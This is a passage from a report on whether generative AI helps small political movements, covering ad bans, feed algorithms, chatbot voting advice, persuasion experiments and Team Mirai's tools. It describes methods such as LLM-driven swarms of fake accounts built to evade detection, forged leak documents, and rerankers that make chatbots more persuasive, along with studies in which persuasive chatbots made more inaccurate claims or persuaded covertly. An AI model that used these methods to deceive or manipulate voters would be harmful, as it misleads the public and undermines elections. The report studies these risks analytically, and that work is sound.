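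*Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) argues instead that targeting favours large parties because small and new ones can't afford the consultants and personal data. That is probably true of elaborate targeting, but AlgoSoc found little of it across 113 elections. In the median election, only about 7 per cent of the budget went to ads with three or more targeting criteria. Most advertisers used a single criterion, typically location, which a local branch can manage without a consultant.

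Because of the withdrawal, a group in the EU that can afford a video for the first time thanks to AI can't legitimately pay Facebook to show it to strangers, which would be the simplest way to use it.

In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) reports that campaigners in three German state elections in 2026 said they had moved the money elsewhere, spending more on events, cinema advertising, regional newspapers and posters. Saxony-Anhalt had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election, only partly because new parties were standing. AlgoSoc had thought a shift to street campaigning unlikely because it takes so many volunteers. Volunteers still have to hang posters even if AI designs them. Dachwitz interviewed only parties with a realistic chance of winning seats and left out the AfD, so we don't know how the smallest parties coped.

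Meta also hasn't kept all political ads out. The Irish Times, in *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026), found Irish politicians still advertising in September 2026, and Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes similar failures during Hungary's election that April. Weak enforcement favours advertisers who don't mind breaking the rules. In *The democracy paradox* (2025), Zoltán Kész, a former Hungarian member of parliament, feared that the withdrawal would help governments that dominate the traditional media. He had Hungary's government in mind, although its side had also been buying most of the country's political ads.

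### Followers and feeds

AI can keep an account supplied with posts, but people still have to want to follow it. Sanseito grew out of YouTube videos during the Covid-19 pandemic and won its first upper house seat in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Around the 2025 election it gained more than 100,000 YouTube subscribers in a few weeks, according to NDTV's *Japan's Far Right Sanseito Party Makes Big Gains In Upper House Election* (2025). A tiny group that starts posting today has no such audience.

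Ranking software offers such a group more hope, because feeds such as TikTok's show videos to people who have never heard of the account. AI lets the group try more often. If each post has a probability q of taking off, the chance that at least one of n posts does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each post has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a hit. A group that publishes 30 posts a month has a 3 per cent chance of at least one hit. If AI lets it publish 300, the chance rises to 26 per cent. The average major German party published about 8,400 posts in the last four weeks of the 2025 campaign, so at the same odds it would expect about eight hits without AI. A first hit probably matters far more to an unknown group than a ninth does to a large party.

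However, q will fall as others publish more, because feeds have limited room. If everyone publishes ten times as much, q drops to about one in ten thousand and the group is back to 3 per cent. The advantage goes to groups that increase their output before their rivals do. German parties' AI posts drew more engagement than their other posts in 2025, but the data couldn't show whether small parties gained more than large ones.

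Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied 24.7 million posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. They judged about 12 per cent of the images and 1.4 per cent of the texts to be AI-made. Ten per cent of the accounts that spread AI images shared 80 per cent of those images.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each image was AI-generated. In a test with equal numbers of real and AI images, its score was consistent with mislabelling about 4 per cent of each kind. At that rate, the true share of AI images would be nearer 9 per cent than the measured 12. The text classifier had the same test score, but a 4 per cent false-alarm rate would flag more texts than it actually flagged, even if none were written by AI, so the text figure is much less reliable.

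Chen and colleagues also identified 303 "superspreaders", using a measure borrowed from academic citations. An account scores h if at least h of its AI posts were each shared at least h times, so a high score requires many widely shared posts. The superspreaders were more likely than others to lean right, to show signs of automation and to subscribe to X Premium. X gives Premium subscribers' posts extra prominence for a few dollars a month, which almost any group can afford. But the study covers accounts, not organisations, so it can't show how many of the superspreaders belonged to small movements.

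The clearest example of a tiny operation reaching a large audience with AI images is a far-right Dutch Facebook page that AlgoSoc's researchers tracked during the 2025 election campaign. The page used AI to make racist images and attacks on politicians, and it had more total engagement than any other political page on Facebook, including those of national politicians. The magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* discovered that two far-right members of parliament ran it, and the scandal forced them to delete it. Because the page was anonymous, its success didn't depend on their names. It may have depended more on the content than on AI, since followers of such pages were sharing crude photomontages long before image generators existed.

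### Georgescu's TikTok campaign

The most dramatic example of an outsider winning votes through social media feeds is Călin Georgescu, a radical nationalist who ran for president of Romania in 2024. He had no party behind him, declared no campaign spending and was in single digits in most polls. On 24 November he won the first round with 23 per cent of the vote. The constitutional court annulled the election on 6 December, and Georgescu was barred from the rerun.

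Two days before the annulment, Romania's president declassified intelligence documents that describe how the videos spread. About 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. One TikTok user paid other users $381,000 within a month. Influencers also took money to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters under their videos supplied Georgescu's name. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of the country's established parties, had paid for that influencer campaign. The party had its own candidate and said it had not meant to help Georgescu.

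Generative AI seems to have played little part in Georgescu's campaign. The best-known videos showed him speaking, riding a horse or practising judo. AI may have written some of the comments, but nobody has shown that it did so on a scale that mattered, and copied comments would have served the same purpose. Some commentators blamed "AI" when they meant TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses videos but doesn't make them. A fringe candidate could evidently reach an enormous audience without generative AI, provided somebody paid for distribution. AI might make the next such campaign cheaper, mainly by replacing people who write comments and run accounts.

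### Imitating a crowd

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) describe how this might work in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text at the same time, so platforms could find them by looking for copies. In a swarm, language models control each account and give it a stable personality and a memory of its earlier conversations. The accounts pursue a common goal but vary their wording and adjust their messages based on the responses they get. One person could supervise thousands of them.

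A movement can use fake accounts to make an opinion look popular. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so someone who sees forty apparent neighbours defending a fringe party may feel safer agreeing. Ranking software may also treat the accounts' replies and shares as signs of interest and show a post to more people.

A fringe group has more to gain from a swarm of fake accounts than an established party does, because a party with hundreds of thousands of members doesn't need fake ones. The fringe group also has less reputation to lose. But besides text, each account needs an email address or phone number, an internet connection that doesn't reveal it as fake, and time to build a believable history. As Musser noted, maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing their posts, and governments and commercial operators already have the infrastructure.

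Schroeder and colleagues warn of a possible effect but do not measure one. The operations OpenAI disrupted in autumn 2026 had mixed results. The Record (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes an Iranian operation whose AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice. The same operators did better by posing as seven invented journalists, getting nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.

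A Russian operation set up a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Real staff and a plausible institution probably helped. A group of forty people could also forge documents, but it would struggle to provide the staff or the institution.

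OpenAI can report only on operations that it caught and that used its own models. A swarm that fooled everyone would not appear in its reports, so the Iranian operation's failure doesn't show that AI comments usually fail.

### News coverage

The officials' denials probably carried some of the Russian claims to people who would never have seen the forgeries. News coverage can likewise spread a small group's claims for free, and the group may not mind if the coverage is hostile.

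For a while, AI material was newsworthy in itself. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (June 2026) reported that AI attack ads, once a laughable idea, were "everywhere". Much of the attention went to well-funded groups in important races. For example, the conservative organisation Citizens for Sanity made AI ads about the Texas Senate race that were shown roughly 1.4 million times on Facebook, according to PolitiFact. As the novelty fades, journalists will probably write only about ads with an important target or sponsor.

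Famous candidates also benefit from material their supporters make. The television personality Spencer Pratt became a prominent candidate in California in 2026 partly through AI videos that put Pratt and rival candidates into comic-book scenes. Fans made many of these videos without the campaign's involvement, as FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports. Pratt was a political outsider but already famous. An unknown activist would have to make the videos alone and find viewers for them.

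### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Small parties can also gain or lose visibility when voters ask a chatbot which party suits them. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles, asking for the three parties that best matched each, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The authority compared the answers with those of two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer.

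Chatbots giving voting advice ranked the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent, according to *AP warns* (2025) by the Dutch privacy watchdog, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots almost never ranked first the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the strict Calvinist SGP or DENK, which appeals to voters with a migration background, according to Security Management. They also ranked the liberal party D66 first much less often. D66 narrowly won the election eight days after the watchdog published its results.

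The test suggests an advantage for large parties with sharply defined positions, although Al Jazeera describes the chatbots as favouring the fringes of the political spectrum. The PVV had been the largest party in parliament, and the SGP, a small party whose positions are also sharply defined, almost never came first.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found something similar in Germany with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and asked it to recommend a party. They compared its advice with a standard formula:

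match with party j = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to experts, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. Positions run from 1 to 11 and importance from 1 to 5. The best match is the party with the score closest to zero. Suppose a voter weights immigration at 5 and taxes at 1. On immigration, she is one point from party A and three points from party B. On taxes, she is five points from A and agrees with B. A scores −10 and B −15, so A is the better match.

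Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70 per cent of respondents. But it recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the Left or the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza can't say why, because nobody can fully trace how the model reaches its advice. Their formula covered only seven parties, so the study doesn't show how Gemini treats a party like the PdF.

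Voting aids such as StemWijzer and the German Wahl-O-Mat apply the same published method to the answers of small and large parties. Small parties lose that protection when voters switch to chatbots. In a Dutch survey cited by AlgoSoc, only 8.4 per cent of people aged 35 to 54 and 5.9 per cent of those 55 and older were likely to ask AI for voting advice. But Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to reach many people who never use voting aids, including those with little interest in politics.

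A small party can try to influence how chatbots describe it by publishing clear statements of its positions, which AI makes easy to write in quantity. Schroeder and colleagues warn of a dishonest version, in which AI swarms fill the web with text so that future models learn from it. Larger organisations can publish more of either kind of text, and they already get far more coverage in the news and in encyclopedias.

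## Whether AI-made messages and chatbots change minds

A movement that gets its material seen still has to convince the people who see it. AI can write material for many readers, such as articles, posts or leaflets, or it can talk with one person and answer that person's objections. Researchers have tested both, mostly in paid surveys, and conversations have usually had the larger effect.

### Written messages

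Early evidence comes from a survey of 8,221 Americans that Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write new articles making the same claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Averaged over the six topics, 24.4 per cent of people who had not read an article on a topic agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's versions.

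When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and picked the best of three drafts, agreement rose to 52.7 per cent, above the rate for the original articles. Even with 2021 software, one volunteer could match the writing of a state-backed operation. That was a low standard, because fewer than 40 per cent of readers found the original articles trustworthy. Most readers probably also had no firm opinion on such obscure claims.

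Later experiments extended the result to ordinary politics. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) found that AI-written messages can shift opinions even on polarised policies. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) found that telling readers AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive. Wack and colleagues found that articles on a real propaganda site stayed about as persuasive after the site began using AI to write them. Groups without a good writer should gain the most from AI-written messages.

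### Conversations

Two large studies of conversations with chatbots appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to discuss politics by text with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's side, compared with a control group.

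Some participants instead read a 200-word message that AI had written. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent further than its written message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 52 per cent further. The messages alone must have moved people by about seven points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversations. This matters for a small group because it can spread a short message far more easily than a nine-minute conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversations over a generic message, perhaps because detecting a three-point gap takes a very large sample.

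In the *Nature* study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in their national election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points. Even the American effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. But as Nature Asia points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in real campaigns.

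The effects faded. In the British study, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the *Nature* study, about a third remained.

### Facts, targeting and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Of eight instructions, the most effective was to give the person plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, and it also outperformed storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Any group can copy this instruction for free.

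Personal targeting, which many people fear most, added little. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. A smaller experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), found a bigger benefit when the model had basic facts about its opponent in a debate. If the larger study is right, small parties lose little by writing messages without detailed voter data, though they still lack the phone numbers and addresses to deliver them.

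The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the fact-heavy instruction, 62 per cent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 per cent. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

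Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. A fringe movement's chatbot could also make more errors if less true evidence supports the movement's positions. But a fringe movement has less reputation to lose than an established party, which would have to check what its chatbot tells voters.

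### AI against skilled human persuaders

Established parties can hire professional persuaders, while small groups usually rely on amateurs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared both professionals and amateurs with AI. The human persuaders had text conversations with strangers about British policy, and the best could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points they moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it.

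| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

A group that replaces amateurs with AI gains 8.2 points per conversation, and a party that replaces professional canvassers gains 5.9. AI therefore narrows the skill gap, at least in text. The experiment didn't cover canvassers talking to people at their doors, which is how large parties normally use them.

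AI's advantage came mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent hours practising against it.

Five to ten months later, the researchers surveyed many of the same people again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A movement would need to talk to people shortly before a vote, or repeatedly.

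### Getting sympathisers to act

Fringe movements often need action from their existing sympathisers more than they need new sympathisers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who talked to the AI about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

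The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, but they increased petition signing mostly among people who did. Instructions that worked well for one purpose did not reliably work for the other. The fact-heavy instruction was the best of eight at changing opinions about the petition and the worst at getting people to sign it. The instruction to help people plan how and when to act was among the best at getting signatures.

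In McCarthy and Zald's terms, these chatbots were turning adherents into constituents. Each signer also gave a name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation, which would help a group with a short mailing list. But signing takes a minute, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation. We can't infer that a chatbot would get the same people to attend weekly meetings, or to sign a group's petition if they might lose their jobs for being linked to it.

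### Can a small group build its own persuader?

A radical group might not want to depend on a large company's chatbot, since the company can refuse to serve it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested an alternative using Llama-3.1-8B, a free model from Meta small enough to run on a laptop. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the small model's effect on opinions from about six points to about nine, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

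The researchers conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. That is true of the small model but not of the second, a version of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 conversations. Those conversations took more than 8,000 hours of paid participants' time, at nine minutes each. A group of forty people couldn't afford to pay for that, but it could use such a model if somebody else published one.

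Most groups wouldn't need to choose replies in this way. Doing so added 2.3 points to the open models' effect on average, but telling a model to use facts added the same amount compared with only asking it to persuade, and costs nothing.

### Positions far from the mainstream

None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot can win support for a neo-Nazi or revolutionary party. Lin and colleagues studied only the two leading candidates in each country. For their first set of issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose positions with moderate public support, so that opinion could move in either direction.

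Some evidence suggests that unpopular positions can gain too. In the comparison with human persuaders, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after the conversation, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. GPT-3's propaganda persuaded some people that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack in Syria, which is far from a mainstream view. But people can accept a claim, or even a policy, without supporting the party behind it.

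The source of a message probably matters more for a fringe party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with people about common economic misconceptions, and it was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. A party's own chatbot is openly biased, so it should also be less persuasive, presumably even more so if the party is widely disliked. A group could hide who runs the chatbot, but would lose trust if people found out. Recruiting people to extremist groups is harder still, and there are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could do it alone.

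### Will anyone talk to a party's chatbot?

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot. They seem not to have minded, since those in the British study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but continued for seven on average. We can't infer much from this about whether they would have started a conversation with a party's chatbot without payment.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and let 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Some of the others used an ordinary version and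 then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The effect on a broader set of questions was just large enough to detect. The single open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. People who had more conversations in which it came up weren't more persuaded, so brief mentions probably don't work well. Users also rated this chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

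A fringe movement doesn't control a popular chatbot, so it couldn't use one to persuade people covertly. It would have to persuade openly, which works much better but requires people to start the conversation, and people rarely raise politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of a week in September 2026, weeks before the US midterms, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude.

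The number of votes a chatbot wins is therefore

V × s × e

where V is the number of voters, s is the share of them who talk to the chatbot without already supporting the party, and e is the share of those people who change their vote. Suppose a fringe party has 10,000 supporters in a region with 1 million voters. If 0.2 per cent of voters talk to its chatbot and 5 per cent of those switch, the party gains

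1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 100 votes

Suppose a fringe movement has 1 per cent of the vote in an electorate of a million, and its chatbot talks to 2,000 people and wins the votes of 5 per cent of them. The movement gains 100 votes, and its share rises to 1.01 per cent. To gain a whole percentage point at the same rate, it would need conversations with 200,000 people, a fifth of all voters. If the 2,000 conversations took place a month before the election and 40 per cent of the effect survived, the gain would shrink to 40 votes. The 5 per cent is a guess, because a shift of ten points on an opinion scale doesn't mean that ten people in a hundred change their vote.

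Ten volunteers could also hold those 2,000 conversations themselves in about 33 hours each, at ten minutes per conversation, although they would probably be less persuasive than the AI. But the party doesn't have 2,000 people who want to talk to it.

### Has the effect of AI on elections been overestimated?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (July 2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, start from the long record of failed attempts to persuade voters. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with very little effect.

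Simon and Altay argue that generative AI doesn't remove the causes of this. People have limited attention, and most follow a few sources that they trust. Those who want misinformation can already find plenty, so making more of it, or making it look better, doesn't create new demand. Campaigns are also slow to change, and in 2024 most used AI for tasks such as drafting emails. They accept that conversations with chatbots can change opinions, but note that the evidence comes from people who were paid to take part.

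But much of their evidence comes from elections in 2023 and 2024, before persuasive chatbots were widespread. A 2024 survey they cite found that only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find or create election information, according to *How AI is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The large experiments of December 2025 also came after their paper, and found effects well above those of ordinary advertising.

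This reply weakens their case about chatbots more than their case about mass persuasion. In the field experiments, personal contact by human campaigners also failed to change votes, so conversation alone isn't enough. Velez and colleagues ran their experiment in 2026 with current models, and it supports Simon and Altay's main point that persuasive content rarely reaches people who aren't looking for it. That could change if many more people start asking chatbots for political advice.

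But Simon and Altay ask whether AI changes election results, and a fringe movement can benefit without doing so. The field experiments they rely on mostly concern American general elections, in which voters already know both parties. People know less about an obscure group, so it has more to tell them. Twitter brought new donors to newcomers in races for Congress but not to established politicians, apparently by informing people that the newcomers existed. A small group could double in size by adding a hundred people to its mailing list, which is too few to affect a national election.

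### When both sides have the same persuader

If every party can use an equally persuasive chatbot, their gains depend on how many people each can get to talk to it. Suppose a large party in the same region has 300,000 supporters, and non-supporters who talk to its chatbot make up 6 per cent of voters. At the same rate of switching, it gains 3,000 votes, 30 times as many as the fringe party, but each party grows by 1 per cent. The fringe party gains more in proportion only if its chatbot attracts more outsiders for its size than the large party's does.

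Chatbots might help small parties more than large ones if people are curious about parties they have never heard of. But a large party can advertise its chatbot, text the voters in its database and have its leader mention it on television. A party that most voters reject will also find it harder to get people to talk to its chatbot than an unknown party will.

Nobody in these experiments heard from both sides. In a real campaign, a voter might talk to two rival chatbots, and their effects would partly cancel. The side with more new information to offer should then have an advantage, and that could be the small party. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

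Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues see possible gains for small charities and grassroots activists, for rich organisations that can deploy the best systems, and for AI companies. The companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, so they could favour one side even if all parties had equal access. Small moderate groups are therefore likely to gain more than small radical ones, because they can use the best commercial models without worrying about refusals and more people will agree to talk to them.

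## Running an organisation with few people

Large parties also pay people to write to donors, answer supporters, draft policy papers, arrange volunteers' shifts and file forms with the election authority. A group of forty people usually leaves this work to whoever has a free evening, and some of it never gets done. American candidates who reported paying for AI mostly bought office tools, so AI may help small campaigns more with this work than with posters and videos.

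### The work of a campaign office

The best measurements are of fundraising emails. In July 2023 Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats, tested two versions of an email across 16 campaigns. People wrote one version alone and the other with Google's chatbot Bard. The Bard version raised 3.5 times as much money per hour of work, according to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024).

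Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* gives a lower figure for the 2024 elections, when Tech for Campaigns said it had cut drafting time by a third. If the emails raised as much as before, they brought in 1.5 times as much money per hour of drafting. The lower figure is more believable because it covers a whole election cycle rather than a first test. Both figures come from an organisation with an interest in promoting such tools.

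Saving time on fundraising emails does not by itself raise more money. Suppose 1 per cent of the people who receive an email give $30. A group with 300 names on its list raises $90, and a party with 300,000 names raises $90,000. If AI cuts the drafting from three hours to two, both save an hour. That hour matters more to the group, whose writer may also be its treasurer, but its email still raises only $90.

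Very small campaigns use these tools. Quiller, a company that serves Democratic campaigns, began by drafting fundraising emails. Digiday's *How political startups are helping small political campaigns scale content and ads* mentions a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, who had one volunteer and used Quiller to write emails faster. A rival, BattlegroundAI, planned to charge $19 a month for unlimited advertising copy. Other software does research that a campaign would once have given an assistant. DonorAtlas collects information about possible donors, which a candidate needs before phoning them, and RivalMind AI compiles files on opponents. Nobody seems to have tested how much time these tools save.

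There are no measurements for most other office work, so the table gives this report's own judgement of what ordinary AI tools can do in 2026.

| Task | What AI can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy papers | Summarise research and write a draft | Decide what the group wants and check the facts |
| Volunteer schedules | Match people to shifts and send reminders | Find people who turn up |
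| Call scripts | Write the script and play the voter in a rehearsal | Make most of the calls |
| Legal forms | Explain the rules and fill in a draft | Sign, pay the fee and answer for mistakes |
| Software | Write websites and small apps | Decide what to build and protect members' data |
| Replies to supporters | Sort messages and draft answers | Deal with complaints and personal matters |

Some trade unions already use AI for the tasks in the table. Britain's Public and Commercial Services Union has used it to let representatives practise recruitment conversations, and a tiny group could do the same with an ordinary chatbot. A Belgian union uses AI to sort the hundreds of emails it receives from members each day. That saves a lot of labour, but a group that gets few emails would save much less.

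AI could also let a few people create paperwork for others. According to Schneier on Security, conservative activists in Georgia and Florida used a tool called EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk. The tool's creator later denied that it uses AI. Election officials have to deal with such challenges whether a person or a program prepared them.

Small campaigns often want experienced people more than faster drafting. In a survey of nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, 49 per cent said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed, and many wanted access to experienced staff and campaign managers. Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* reports that cheaper production now lets consultants accept clients they would have turned away. Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital said that one employee could now do in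 a few hours a production that used to cost $20,000 to $30,000, so a state house candidate could afford it. But the article also cites a University of Texas report, which found that many small campaigns lack the money and expertise to get the most out of AI.

The large parties have the same tools and more specialists to run them. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Republican operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them. The Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, but lets them use Gemini to write code and analyse data. A small group is free of such rules, which gives it an advantage at least until the large parties relax them. In March 2026 an interviewee told Davis Vanguard to expect "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries", but nobody has yet published a count that would confirm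 this.

### What Team Mirai built

The most thorough attempt to replace staff with software is Team Mirai, the Japanese party that the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in May 2025. A year earlier, Anno had run for governor of Tokyo without a party. An AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream (Schneier and Sanders 2026, *Rewiring Democracy Now*). One person spending two minutes on each answer would have had to work about 17 hours a day. Anno won more than 150,000 votes and came fifth among 56 candidates.

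Anno also put his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and invited the public to edit it. According to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), this produced 104 proposals, of which he accepted 85. For the party's 2025 manifesto, the team added a chatbot that discussed people's ideas with them and filed the proposals. Proposals rose to about 9,700, with 98 per cent coming through the chatbot.

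The party accepted 348 of these. It accepted 190 of the roughly 9,500 proposals that the chatbot filed, or about 2 per cent, and around four-fifths of the 200 or so that people filed themselves. The 2 per cent understates the influence of the chatbot proposals, because the policy team also drew on at least 95 others when it combined related ideas. Still, making it easy to propose a change mostly brought in proposals that the party didn't adopt, and somebody had to sort them. Reading 9,500 proposals for one minute each would take almost 160 hours.

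An AI interviewer came next. It questions people about a bill or policy and asks them to explain their answers. By December 2025 it had held more than 8,200 interviews lasting about 5,000 hours in total. The average was about 37 minutes, but Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short, so a few very long sessions must account for much of the total. AI condensed more than 36,000 messages about a bill to shrink Japan's parliament into thirteen findings, with links to individual interviews. Anno admits that participants may not be typical and that the AI may distort what they say. He uses the interviews to find ideas and doesn't count them as votes.

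The party's other software includes a site that explains bills in plain language, which had 440,000 views in its first two days, and a site that publishes the party's finances. A small team could build this much partly because it relied heavily on the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Anno still led the engineering on some of the tools after winning a seat in the upper house in July 2025.

Few parties use AI to collect opinions in this way. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* observes that candidates more often use it to broadcast their own message, and cites a British member of parliament who drew scorn for offering constituents an AI copy of himself.

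### Its money and staff

Team Mirai was small but not poor. *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円 ネット広告に4096万円* (日本時事新聞, 2026) analyses its accounts for 2025, which list 337 million yen of income (about $2.2 million), 59 per cent of it from individual donors. Only 1,657 people paid membership fees, which brought in 15 million yen. The party also received 48 million yen in public subsidies after Anno won its first seat. It spent 186 million yen, and the table shows some of the main items.

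| Item | Million yen |
|---|---|
| Deposits for candidates | 45.0 |
| Online advertising | 41.0 |
| Staff | 34.6 |
| Video production | 4.5 |
| Systems and servers, from the research budget | 3.4 |
| Printing leaflets and posters | 2.5 |

The party's staff costs would cover eight or nine people at 500,000 yen a month from May to December. Office costs were only 350,000 yen, so the party saved money by having almost no premises. But it spent twelve times as much on online advertising as on systems and servers. It paid X 14.4 million yen of the advertising money on 17 and 19 July, just before the upper house election on 20 July. Google received 3.6 million yen, less than a tenth of the total.

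AI could not have paid the deposits Team Mirai needed to field candidates. Japan requires 3 million yen for each constituency candidate in an upper house election and 6 million for each name on the national list. Team Mirai paid its deposits between 16 and 23 June 2025, and in the same week it received 21 million yen from a political group that Anno heads. Anno also lent the party 20 million yen. A group of forty without a wealthy or well-connected founder might not have been able to field any candidates, even with excellent software.

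As its income grew, the party hired people. Schneier and Sanders report that it used some of its public funding to employ engineers, including the lead developer of the finance site.

### Why it won eleven seats

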